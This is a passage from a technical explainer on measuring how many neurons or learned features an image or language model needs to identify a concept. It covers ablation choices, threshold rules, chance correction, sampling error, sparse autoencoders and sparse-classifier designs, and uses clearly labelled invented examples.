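The rows for the other replacements show that the registers can hold almost any realistic values, although zero ablation alone would suggest that these networks depend heavily on what the registers contain. The disturbance from zeroing also grew from layer to layer, and by the last layer of DINOv3 it had changed the attention pattern more than 100 times as much as mean ablation had. Mean ablation can still reveal a dependence. When Parodi and colleagues applied it to the token that collects information for the final decision, accuracy fell to 0.1%, as it did with zero. They recommend checking any zero ablation by also substituting the mean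 or values from other images.

Neither of these image studies counted the neurons needed for a single concept under different replacement values. More direct evidence comes from language models. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zero ablation required keeping more components than mean ablation did to maintain good performance. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), zeroing 71–95% of the connections cut accuracy to below 0.4% in models with at least 410 million parameters. Using means instead of zeros gave accuracy between 14% and 68% across the models tested.

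### A neuron's other roles

Silencing a whole neuron removes its response to every concept, whatever the replacement value. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a neuron in the last stage of ResNet-50, neuron 136, that responds strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals. Silencing it to test "ski resort" would also disturb the evidence about dogs. If the contrast set contains dogs, the change in balanced accuracy combines the two effects.

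Oikarinen and Weng also measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from the images that activate it most. They zeroed each ResNet-50 filter in turn and recorded the change in accuracy and loss on every ImageNet validation image. They ranked the images by the filter's average response and added up the absolute changes. If zeroing a filter affected all images equally, the top 10% would account for 10% of the total.

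| Images with the highest responses | First layer | Last stage | All filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

A filter's strongest responses matter more than average, especially in the last stage, but most of the effect comes from its other responses. A filter that looks like a snow detector from its top 100 images may therefore affect decisions about many images without snow. Some of this spread may come from setting the filter to zero, which also removes its usual level of activity and so disturbs images on which its response is ordinary.

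Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, propose silencing a neuron only when its response is in the range typical of the concept:

$$[\mu_c-\tau\sigma_c,\;\mu_c+\tau\sigma_c].$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's responses to examples of the concept, and $\tau$ is normally 2.5. Responses in this range become zero, and all others stay as they are.

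All their tests used language models. In GPT-2, trained to sort texts into 14 topics, they masked half of the neurons in the second-to-last layer. Silencing whole neurons lowered accuracy by 81 points on the target topic and 15 on the others. Masking only the ranges lowered it by 78 and 1.5 points, respectively. The effect was much less specific to the target topic in Llama-3.2-3B, where masking ranges in 30% of the neurons lowered accuracy on the other topics by 66 points, compared with 91 for silencing whole neurons.

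The method may not transfer easily to image classifiers. Haider and colleagues assume that a neuron's responses to each concept follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, but a ReLU can produce many exact zeros. Suppose a neuron's response is 12 for a quarter of the zebra images and 0 for the rest. Its mean for zebras is 3 and its standard deviation is 5.2. The range then runs from −10 to 16, which includes every response to a zebra and probably most responses to other images, so masking the range would have nearly the same effect as silencing the whole neuron.

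## Setting the accuracy threshold and reading off the number

After choosing a ranking, a readout and any replacement values, a researcher tests top-$k$ sets of increasing size. The results form a curve,

$$P(k)=A(c,S_k),$$

where $S_k$ is the top-$k$ set and $P(k)$ is the score when only those neurons are available. In a layer of $n$ neurons, $P(n)$ is the ceiling. $P(0)$ is the score with no neurons, which is 50% for balanced accuracy. The attribute count is the smallest tested $k$ that satisfies a stopping rule, so one curve can give several counts.

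### Four rules and one curve

This invented curve gives the balanced accuracy for zebras in a layer of 512 neurons.

| Neurons | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 50% | 62% | 68% | 75% | 80% | 84% | 86% | 88% | 89% | 90% |

The simplest rule sets an absolute score:

$$P(k)\ge t.$$

At $t=80\%$, the count is 10. This rule suits anyone who needs a classifier of a given quality, and it applies the same standard to every network. But for some concepts, accuracy never reaches the threshold. The VGG-16 that Bau and colleagues studied identifies ski resorts with a balanced accuracy of 81.4%, so no number of its neurons is enough to reach a threshold of 85%.

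A share of the ceiling is always within reach:

$$P(k)\ge q\,P(n).$$

At $q=90\%$, the zebra score must reach 81%, which takes 20 neurons. This rule measures how concentrated the layer's evidence is, regardless of its quality. Some researchers subtract a fixed tolerance from the ceiling instead. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) uses a tolerance of 0.5 and reports that about 400 neurons, or 4% of the total, were enough to label words by grammatical type or meaning in two language models. On the zebra curve, a tolerance of half a point requires 89.5%, which only the full layer reaches.

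When the tolerance is small, the count is sensitive to slight changes in it because most accuracy curves are nearly flat near the ceiling. In *AnyBottle* (2026), Stammer, Rao and colleagues built small image classifiers by adding learned features one at a time until each classifier roughly matched a larger reference classifier. On ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, the small classifiers needed 33.7 features on average and finished 0.09 points above the reference on validation images. With a looser tolerance, they needed only 25 and finished 0.19 points below it.

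The next rule uses the share of the ceiling above chance:

$$\frac{P(k)-P(0)}{P(n)-P(0)}\ge q.$$

At $q=90\%$, the zebra score must reach 50 + 0.9 × 40 = 86%, which takes 30 neurons. The ratio is 0 for an empty set and 1 for the full layer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ratio for sets of language-model neurons and measures the baseline by setting every neuron under study to its mean. The ratio becomes unstable when the ceiling is close to chance. With a ceiling of 52%, a one-point error in the score changes the ratio by 0.5.

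The last rule looks for the point where the curve levels off, often called the elbow. *Universal and Automatic Elbow Detection for Learning the Effective Number of Components* (2023) gives a formula for a falling error curve. For a rising score it becomes

$$k^*=\arg\max_k\left[P(k)-\frac{P(k_{\max})-P(0)}{k_{\max}}\,k\right],$$

where $k_{\max}$ is the largest size tested. The formula picks the point at which the curve is highest above a straight line joining its two ends. For zebras, that point is 50 neurons.

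The elbow method doesn't require the researcher to choose a percentage, but its result depends on the range of sizes they choose to test. If the researcher had stopped at 100 neurons, the same formula would have given 20, even with the same scores. Plotting $k$ on a logarithmic axis can also move the elbow.

*Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* (Schubert, 2022) documents this problem in clustering, where researchers use elbows to choose the number of groups in a dataset. A popular detector called Kneedle correctly found three overlapping groups when the search went up to 10, but found five when it went up to 25. It also found four or five groups in evenly scattered data with no groups. Schubert recommends abandoning the elbow method. Classifier scores at least have a meaningful ceiling, but an elbow in their curve still needs to be reported with the range of $k$ tested.

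A related approach is to stop when adding more neurons no longer helps. Stammer and colleagues, for example, end their search after a set number of rounds without improvement. The result then depends on that number, and the search can stop during a long plateau and miss a later improvement.

### Half the ceiling or nearly all of it

Agrawal and colleagues reported how many filters were needed to reach 50% and 90% of the ceiling in average precision. These are some of their counts for the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet before fine-tuning.

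| Class | 50% of ceiling | 90% of ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Dog | 2 | 30 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 |
| Airplane | 15 | 40 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Sheep | 20 | 50 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |
| Median of all 20 classes | 10 | 40 |

No single factor converts the counts between columns, because they rise fifteenfold for people and dogs, fourfold for sofas and only two and a half times for sheep. The order of the classes also changes, with sheep needing more filters than birds at 50% but fewer at 90%.

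A low threshold can also hide large differences between classes. In the last fully connected layer before the output, after fine-tuning, 18 of the 20 classes needed just one neuron to reach half of the ceiling, but from 2 to 32 neurons to reach 90% of it. From the lower threshold alone, a researcher might conclude that nearly every class had something like a grandmother cell.

Comparisons between networks can reverse in the same way. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) trained two versions of the language model GPT-2 Small, one normally and one to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its internal representation of words. Both completed sentences with the right name more than 99% of the time. Elimadi then counted how many connections each version needed to recover a given share of its performance above a baseline.

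| Share recovered | Normal training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The normally trained version appears simpler at 70% and eight times more complex at 95%. Elimadi regards sets that recover less than 85% as too incomplete to explain the behaviour, which favours the lower rows of the table. This cut-off is a judgement, and reporting the whole table lets readers apply a different one.

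The gap between thresholds also shows how the remaining evidence is spread across features. Stammer and colleagues report how many features their classifiers need to reach 90%, 95% and 98% of their full balanced accuracy. For three collections of ImageNet photographs, 27 features or fewer were enough for 90%, and 98% required only a handful more. For seven kinds of skin lesion, 90% required 135 features, and 98% required more than twice as many. These counts are for distinguishing all the classes in a collection, so they are not comparable with the 2014 filter counts.

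### Credit for guessing

With only the top 20 neurons working, Bau and colleagues' network identified ski resorts with a balanced accuracy of 77.7%, compared with 81.4% for the full layer. Two versions of a 90% rule disagree about whether that is enough:

$$\frac{77.7}{81.4}=95.5\%,\qquad \frac{77.7-50}{81.4-50}=\frac{27.7}{31.4}=88.2\%.$$

The 20 neurons meet the threshold if it is a percentage of the full ceiling accuracy, but not if it is a percentage of only the part above chance. A network with no working neurons scores 50% by guessing, which is 61% of the ceiling, so a 60% threshold without the correction for chance would give a count of zero.

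An uncorrected share $q$ of the ceiling is equivalent to a smaller share of the part above chance:

$$q'=\frac{q\,P(n)-P(0)}{P(n)-P(0)}.$$

For ski resorts, reaching 90% of the ceiling takes only 74% of the possible improvement over guessing. For a concept with a ceiling of 60%, it takes only 40%. With a ceiling of 55%, the threshold is 49.5%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing, so an empty set of neurons passes. The concepts that a layer identifies worst can therefore seem to need the fewest neurons, so balanced accuracy should normally be corrected for chance before it is compared across concepts.

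The correction matters less for average precision when a concept is rare. Ranking the images at random gives an average precision close to the concept's share of the test images, which is low for most of the 20 classes in the 2014 study. But people are by far the most common object in that collection, so a higher baseline may partly explain why one filter reaches half of the ceiling for people.

### Gaps between the tested sizes

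If a curve first passes the threshold at a tested size $k$, and the previous tested size was $k'$, the exact count lies between $k'+1$ and $k$. Even with these ranges, whether sheep or birds need more filters in the 2014 study depends on the threshold. At 50% of the ceiling, sheep need 16 to 20 filters and birds need 11 to 15. At 90%, sheep need 46 to 50 and birds need 51 to 80.

Equal counts are less informative. Elimadi's sizes roughly double from one to the next, so a tie at 1,000 connections means each network needs between 513 and 1,000, and one could need almost twice as many as the other. At the 90% threshold, the ranges are 2,001 to 4,000 and 513 to 1,000, which do not overlap.

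Doubling the set size each time keeps the relative error about the same for small and large sets. A binary search can then narrow the range, taking at most five tests for a count between 51 and 80.

A binary search can fail if the score falls as neurons are added. Curves for single examples can be especially erratic. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes one sentence on which a language model's error was 0.267 with 31 connections but rose to around 80 when more were included. Because a curve like this may cross the threshold several times, it is worth reporting both the first size that passes and the size from which every larger tested set also passes.

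A falling curve, like some of Fong and Vedaldi's for segmentation, also makes "the ceiling" ambiguous, because the full layer may not have the highest score. If the ceiling is the full layer's score, a smaller set of neurons can exceed 100% of it. Using the peak score instead raises the threshold and may raise the count.

### Sampling error at the crossing point

A different set of test photographs would give slightly different scores. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $N$ independent images, the standard error is

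$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

At 80% accuracy on 200 images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 2.8 percentage points. About two thirds of such test sets would give a score within 2.8 points of the true accuracy, and about 95% would give one within 5.5 points.

An error in the accuracy score changes the neuron count more where the curve is flatter. Between 10 and 20 neurons, the zebra curve rises by 0.4 points per neuron, so a 2-point error shifts the count by about 5 neurons. Between 50 and 100 neurons, the curve rises by only 0.02 points per neuron, so the same error shifts the count by about 100. Counts are therefore much less certain when the threshold is near the accuracy ceiling.

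The ski-resort result shows that a small difference in accuracy can decide whether a network passes. To reach 90% of the accuracy above chance, the network would need a balanced accuracy of 78.3%, about 0.6 points more than it scored. Each of the 100 ski-resort photographs in the test set was worth half a point, so recognizing one or two more would have been enough to pass.

Researchers can express this uncertainty as a range of counts by resampling the images, a method called the bootstrap:

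1. Save the classifier's output for every test image at every tested $k$, including the full layer.
2. Draw a new set of concept images at random from the originals, equal in number and with replacement, so that some images appear more than once and others not at all. Do the same for the contrast images.
3. Recalculate the whole curve, including the ceiling, and apply the stopping rule.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the counts.

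Suppose the zebra curve came from 100 zebras and 100 horses, and the rule is an absolute score of 80%. If the scores for different sizes rise and fall together, the count will be 5 in about 6% of the draws, 10 in about half, 20 in about 40% and at least 30 in about 5%. The result would then be 10 neurons, with a range of 5 to 30. More images narrow the range slowly. In tests on ResNet-50, *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found that the error of most scores shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ images, so halving it takes four times as many images.

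It matters that the reduced set of neurons and the full layer are tested on the same sampled images, because both tend to fail on the same difficult photographs. Treating their errors as independent would usually overstate the uncertainty in the reduced set's accuracy as a share of the full layer's.

Resampling can also show whether a difference between two sets is larger than chance variation. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) draws two new versions of each 200-prompt test set, scores the same set of components on both, and measures the difference. This difference serves as a noise floor for judging the loss in score when components chosen on one kind of prompt are tested on another.

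These ranges cover only the choice of test images. Different ranking images might put other neurons at the top, and different training images would give a probe other weights. To include this variation, a researcher has to repeat the ranking and training on resampled data, without letting copies of the same image appear in both the training and test sets. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measures how much the selected sets change by dividing the number of components two sets share by the number of distinct components in the two sets combined. If a quarter of the neurons in a top-20 set change, the count is still 20, but the old and new sets share only 15 of 25 distinct neurons, a score of 0.6.

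Testing many sizes tends to make the reported count too low and the score at that size too high, because each size below the true crossing has some chance of passing by luck and the rule stops at the first one that does. Stammer and colleagues warn that a stopping rule can overfit the validation images, and they compare validation and test results to detect this. The safest procedure is to choose $k$ on one set of images and check its score on another.

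### Averaging across concepts

Researchers studying many concepts can average the accuracy curves and read one count off the result, or find each concept's count and average the counts. The two methods can give very different answers. Suppose a layer identifies tigers with a balanced accuracy of 90% once 5 neurons are available, and okapis with the same accuracy once 100 are. Below those numbers of neurons, the balanced accuracy for each concept is 50%. At any threshold above 50% and up to 90%, the counts are 5 and 100, which average 52.5.

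The averaged curve is at 70% accuracy from 5 to 99 neurons and at 90% from 100 onwards. A threshold of 70% gives a count of 5, although the layer still cannot identify okapis with 5 neurons. A threshold of 80% gives a count of 100, which is 20 times the number needed to identify tigers. Fong and Vedaldi's levelling-off points come from averaged curves like this one.

Individual counts avoid this problem, but the choice between mean and median still matters. At 90% of the ceiling, the 20 counts in the 2014 study have a median of 40 and a mean of 48.5. The mean is higher because a few classes need 80 or 100 filters. If some concepts never reach an absolute threshold, they have no count, so the mean is undefined. Leaving them out would make the layer look more efficient than it is. The median can still be computed by ranking these concepts above the highest count, as long as more than half of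 the concepts have a count.

The order of averaging also affects shares of the ceiling. Suppose chance is 50% and 20 neurons give 80% accuracy on tigers, with a ceiling of 90%, and 60% on okapis, with a ceiling of 60%. Their shares above chance are 75% and 100%, which average 87.5%. Averaging the scores and ceilings first gives 70% and 75%, for a share above chance of 80%. The 20 neurons therefore meet an 85% threshold only if the shares are calculated before averaging. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) identifies such details of the calculation as a source of variation in language-model results.

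### Accuracy, average precision and F1

Even on the same images, different scores can give different counts. F1 combines precision $p$ and recall $r$ at a fixed cut-off:

$$F_1=\frac{2pr}{p+r}.$$

This invented test has 100 zebras and 9,900 other animals.

| Neurons | Zebras accepted | Others accepted | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 99.0% | 50.0% | 0.00 |
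| 10 | 90 | 990 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0.15 |
| 50 | 90 | 99 | 98.9% | 94.5% | 0.62 |
| 512 | 95 | 10 | 99.9% | 97.4% | 0.93 |

With the threshold set at 90% of the ceiling, the number of neurons needed is zero using ordinary accuracy, 10 using balanced accuracy, and 50 using balanced accuracy corrected for chance. It is 512 using F1, because F1 depends on how many of the accepted images show other animals.

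Average precision also penalizes these false alarms, but it depends only on how the images are ranked. If silencing neurons lowers every image's zebra score by the same amount, average precision does not change. With a fixed cut-off, however, the classifier may now reject most of the zebras, which lowers F1 and balanced accuracy. A neuron count based on average precision therefore requires only that the remaining neurons can still rank the images, while a count based on F1 also requires the old cut-off to work.

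*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) compared how well different scores matched neurons with their known concepts, using cases such as output neurons, whose categories are fixed by training. Among four of these scores, the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision estimates, did best at 0.84, followed by F1 at 0.81, balanced accuracy at 0.80 and ordinary accuracy at 0.72. The paper suggests that reducing each response to "on" or "off" discards useful information, and that no single cut-off suits every neuron. Average precision is therefore a good choice for ranking individual neurons, but a count of the neurons needed by a classifier that must accept or reject images should use a score that includes the classifier's cut-off.

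## Counting learned features instead of neurons

In most of the counts so far, the unit of evidence is the neuron. Neurons are convenient to count because they are already separate units in the network, but training does not ensure that each one carries a single piece of evidence.

### Neurons with several meanings

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, as the ResNet-50 neuron for snow and dog-like animals does. An attribute count for "ski resort" includes the whole neuron, although only its response to snow helps identify ski resorts. Evidence for a concept can also be spread across many neurons, none of which is very informative alone.

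Superposition is a common explanation for polysemantic neurons. A network with more concepts to represent than neurons can store them along overlapping directions in the layer's response space. Each direction is a fixed set of weights for adding up the neurons' responses. Superposition isn't the only possible cause, because Norrenbrock and colleagues found polysemantic neurons in classifiers whose design rules it out in the last layer before the output.

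Whether two things are "unrelated" depends on the vocabulary used to describe them. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites Nick Cammarata's argument that a "cat-and-car" neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 detects a single shape that cats and cars share. The neuron would then have one meaning but no everyday name.

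### Rotating the axes

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the task is to tell three zebras from three horses.

| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra A | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Zebra B | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Zebra C | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Horse A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Horse B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Horse C | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Neither neuron alone can exceed 67% balanced accuracy at any cut-off. Together they separate zebras from horses perfectly, because their responses add up to 4 for every zebra and 2 for every horse. At a threshold of 90%, the count is therefore two neurons.

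Now plot each image as a point, with neuron 1 on the horizontal axis and neuron 2 on the vertical axis, and rotate the axes by 45 degrees. The new coordinates are

$$u=\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{x_2-x_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

Every zebra has $u\approx2.83$ and every horse has $u\approx1.41$, while $v$ takes the same three values for both animals. So $u$ alone is enough to tell them apart, and the count is one. The images and the information in the layer are the same as before.

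The rotation can make other concepts harder to identify. Suppose Zebra A, Zebra B and Horse A are the only animals standing in water. Neuron 1 alone is enough to identify water, since its response is at least 2 for these three and at most 1 for the others. After the rotation, neither $u$ nor $v$ alone is enough.

If researchers could choose a new direction for each concept, the count would be one for any concept that a linear probe can identify, because the probe's weights define a direction. The count is informative only if researchers choose the directions without using the concept's labels. Random directions are a poor choice because they concentrate evidence less than single neurons do, as in the AlexNet experiment described earlier.

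### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that finds directions without labels. It takes the list of responses $h$ from one layer, rewrites it as a list of learned features $f$, and uses those features to reconstruct the original list:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d.$$

Training adjusts the weights $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the constants $b_e$ and $b_d$ to minimize

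$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i.$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes active features, so most features are zero for any given input. Training the autoencoder does not change the classifier. Unlike a rotation, which replaces two axes with two others, an autoencoder can have many more features than the layer has neurons.

A Top-K autoencoder drops the second term and keeps only the $K$ features with the highest scores for each input. This $K$ is not an attribute count, because an autoencoder may use 64 features to describe a whole photograph even when one of them is enough to identify the zebra in it.

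### When one feature is enough

Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as a set of points in response space. A ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, which is a straight line in two dimensions. Zhang and colleagues prove that one such feature can separate the concept's points $C$ from all other points $D$ exactly when

$$\mathrm{Conv}(C)\cap\overline{\mathrm{Conv}(D)}=\varnothing.$$

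$\mathrm{Conv}$ is the convex hull, which in two dimensions is the shape inside a rubber band stretched around the points. The bar adds the edge of the shape. The condition is that the two hulls do not touch. If all the zebras are on one side of a straight line, everything between them is too, so a line that separates the two groups of points must also separate their hulls. In the example above, the hulls are two parallel line segments, and one feature is enough.

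If horses surround the zebras in a ring, the hulls overlap and no single line works, but three lines can enclose the zebras in a triangle. Zhang and colleagues combine features in this way, identifying a concept only when all the selected features are active. Some finite set of features can then separate the concept exactly when

$$\mathrm{Conv}(C)\cap\overline{D}=\varnothing,$$

so no other points may lie among the concept's own. If zebras surround the horses instead, no number of features works under this rule.

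These conditions establish whether suitable features could exist, but training may not find them. The researchers tested this on eight artificial clusters of points in a plane. For a cluster surrounded by others, the best single ReLU feature had an F1 score of 0.405, and seven features together reached 0.887. A cluster at the edge needs only one boundary, and some autoencoders identified it perfectly with one feature. Another autoencoder needed three features to reach 0.996, and its best single feature scored only 0.475, so the higher count came from the autoencoder rather than the shape of the concept.

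### The limit on small sets

Combining features allows a layer to represent more concepts than it has features. If each concept needs its own set of at most $k$ features out of $d$, the number of concepts $N$ cannot exceed the number of such sets:

$$N\le\sum_{j=1}^{\min(k,d)}\binom{d}{j}.$$

For 512 features and $k=2$, the limit is

$$512+\frac{512\times511}{2}=512+130{,}816=131{,}328.$$

By the same calculation, 49 features have 1,225 sets of one or two, more than the 1,189 concepts that Fong and Vedaldi tested.

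Far fewer sets are usable in practice. Under this rule, a pair of features that are never active together cannot identify anything. Even if each feature were active on 1% of images, independently of the others, a given pair would be active together on only about 5 images in 50,000. In a Top-K autoencoder, no set of more than $K$ features is ever active together. Different sets can also select the same images. If a "fur" feature is active whenever a "cat" feature is, adding "fur" to "cat" does not change the selection. Many of the remaining sets will select images that match no concept of interest.

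A larger set of features can still help. In the study's tests on photographs, when ReLU autoencoders had similar numbers of features active per input, those with more features in total tended to reach their best score using fewer of them.

### Five features for a tench

Those photographs came from Imagenette, a collection of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Zhang and colleagues trained autoencoders on 768 responses from DINOv3, a vision transformer. They ranked the learned features by individual F1 score for a class and tested sets of up to 20 top-ranked features, again requiring every feature in the set to be active. In a ReLU autoencoder with 12,288 features, F1 for "tench", a freshwater fish, was 0.446 with one feature and 0.768 with five.

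Under this rule, each additional feature can only reject more inputs, which may include images of tench as well as false alarms. In autoencoders with few active features, different features tended to cover different examples of a class, so F1 usually fell as more were added to the rule. With somewhat more features active, F1 often rose and then fell, and with many active, it rose slowly. Unlike this rule, a probe can ignore an unhelpful feature, so counts from the two methods are not interchangeable.

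One well-chosen direction is nearly enough to identify tench. The ReLU autoencoder needed five features because it had none close to that direction. In one Top-K autoencoder, a single feature scored 0.98. Of the ten classes, tench was also the easiest for a linear classifier to separate from the rest, with an error rate of about 1 in 100,000 on the training data.

A Top-K feature also depends on the other features, because it is active only when fewer than $K$ of them have higher scores. Zhang and colleagues give an example with $K=2$ and three features whose scores for an input $x$ are $1$, $x+2$ and $2-x$. The first feature is active at $x=-2$ and at $x=2$, but not at $x=0$, where both of the others score 2. A ReLU feature cannot have such a gap, because it is active on only one side of a boundary. Identifying a tench with one Top-K feature may therefore require calculating the scores of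 thousands of features.

This may explain why single Top-K features did so well. The study covered 15 concepts: the ten Imagenette classes and five levels of star rating for written reviews. For 12 of them, a single Top-K feature gave the best result across both types of autoencoder. Among ReLU autoencoders alone, several features together gave the best result for 13 of the 15 concepts.

The autoencoder's training data also matter. When the researchers left tench out of the training data, the best set of Top-K features still identified it with an F1 of 0.80. Features learned from other classes can therefore partly replace a dedicated one, but a concept may need more features simply because the training data didn't include it.

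### The top one and the top five

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained probes on learned features for six image collections, covering objects, scenes, food, textures and facial emotions. The features came from the responses of two vision transformers: CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. Each method produced 12,288 features, with about 128 active at a time.

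The team's own method, ConSDL, replaces the autoencoder's one-step calculation of $f$ with a separate search for the best sparse list for each input. Another method in the comparison, MP-SAE, picks features one at a time, each to account for what the previous ones did not.

For each category, the researchers used 50 training images to find the features whose average responses differed most between that category and the others. They used the top feature's response directly as a score and trained a logistic regression on the top five. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the six collections.

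| Method | CLIP, top 1 | CLIP, top 5 | DINOv2, top 1 | DINOv2, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConSDL | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| ReLU autoencoder | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Top-K autoencoder | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MP-SAE | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

These scores measure the area under the precision-recall curve, not accuracy. Average precision estimates the same area, and a random ranking would score only about 0.001 for one of ImageNet's 1,000 equally common classes. A single feature is therefore highly informative, but even five leave many errors. With ConSDL on CLIP, going from one feature to five raised the score by only 0.03. Converting these results into an attribute count relative to the ceiling would also require the score with all the features available.

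A count based on learned features can change when researchers retrain the autoencoder. Choi and colleagues trained each method several times on the same data from different random starting points, then paired the most similar features across runs. On CLIP, the average cosine similarity between paired features, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.53 for ReLU autoencoders and 0.78 for ConSDL. The top five features from one run may therefore have no close equivalents in the next.

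The features can also be broader or narrower. One ReLU feature responded to beer bottles and related objects, while five similar ConSDL features responded to more specific things, such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. Quadrupling the number of ConSDL features replaced one "golden retriever" feature with six, including features for fur, tails and muzzle shapes. If a classifier needs several narrow features to match one broad feature, the count rises even though the concept and the network are the same.

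### Classifiers trained to use five features

Another approach is to change the classifier itself until a few features are enough. Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Take 5*, did this with the SLDD-Model, which uses an average of five features per class from a shared pool of 50. The "features" here are neurons in the last layer before the output. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, with a penalty that encourages its neurons to respond to different parts of the image. (For ImageNet, the researchers skipped this step and used an existing ResNet-50.)
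2. Select 50 of its 2,048 last-layer neurons.
3. Fit a new output layer with an average of at most five nonzero weights per class, using the method of Wong and colleagues.
4. Fix that output layer and train the rest of the network further, so that the neurons adapt to it.

The ImageNet results show how much the last step contributes.

| Version of ResNet-50 | Choosing from 2,048 neurons | Choosing from 50 neurons |
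|---|---|---|
| Original, all weights | 76.1% | not applicable |
| Five per class, before further training | 62.2% | 44.8% |
| Five per class, after further training | 76.7% | 72.8% |

With five neurons per class from the pool of 50, accuracy was 44.8% when the neurons responded as they did in the original network. Accuracy rose by 28 points after training changed their responses, so the count of five describes the redesigned network, not the original.

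Later versions simplified the output layer. *Q-SENN* (2023) restricted the size of the layer's weights, so each feature counts for a class, against it or not at all. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) introduced the equal-weight design that MonoQPM builds on, and gave every class exactly five of the 50 features. An optimization program chooses features that correlate with their classes and differ from one another, and gives no two classes the same five. The 50 features form 2,118,760 possible sets of five, more than enough for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. After further training, QPM scored 74.2% on ImageNet. *DINO-QPM* (2026) adapts the design to visual foundation models, which are large general-purpose image networks.

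Because QPM's classes share features, the number of features that matter depends on which classes are being compared. Its lists for Rottweilers and Dobermans share four features, and the remaining feature in each list responds to the dog's head. Only those two features affect which of the two breeds scores higher. As this design would predict, QPM classified a Doberman as a Rottweiler when the dog's head was not visible in the photograph. Choosing among all 1,000 classes involves the whole pool of 50 features.

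Each of the five features may also have more than one meaning. On ImageNet, QPM uses each feature for 100 classes on average. In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock and colleagues looked for separate meanings by recording which neurons in earlier layers were active when training images activated a feature. They then grouped images with similar patterns, using a statistical criterion to choose the number of groups. They found an average of 2.58 groups per feature in a network trained on bird species and 4.93 in one trained on ImageNet. Five ImageNet features would therefore have about 25 meanings in total, though a class may use only some of these.

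The groups seem to reflect real distinctions in the network. In networks trained on both birds and cars, the method separated the two completely within every shared feature, without using labels that marked them as birds or cars. Splitting features also shortened the lists of possible classes that the classifier output when the lists had to include the correct class 88% of the time. On ImageNet, the lists were 66% as long as they were without splitting.

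### Evidence in favour of neurons

Small sets of learned features do not always do better than small sets of neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* compares neurons with features from transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce a layer's output from its input. The researchers kept only the strongest neuron responses and treated a neuron's positive and negative responses as separate units. In all eight comparisons, probes on small sets of these units did at least as well as probes on transcoder features. This evidence comes from language models, whose neurons often differ in design from the ReLU filters in most of the image classifiers discussed here.

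One reason may be that many learned features are close copies of neurons. In the later layers of several models, more than half of all transcoder activity came from features that closely matched a single neuron. These features were more likely than others to reappear when the researchers retrained the transcoder.

Transcoders did better on narrow concepts, such as particular two-word phrases, but probes on neurons still had an average AUROC of 0.988 across 1,500 phrases. The researchers also checked whether the text that most strongly activated each selected unit contained the phrase. The text contained it for 75.6% of the phrases when the unit was a transcoder feature, but for almost none when it was a neuron. A neuron can therefore be very useful for identifying a concept in a test even if it responds most strongly to something else.

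## Checking whether the number is a true minimum

A ranked count is an upper bound on the true minimum. If the top 20 neurons reach the threshold, the minimum is at most 20, but it could be as low as 3. The researcher has tested at most one set of each size, and the neurons ranked 2nd, 60th and 300th, for example, might reach the threshold together. To prove that 20 is the minimum, the researcher would have to show that every smaller set fails.

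### Four checks, from cheap to expensive

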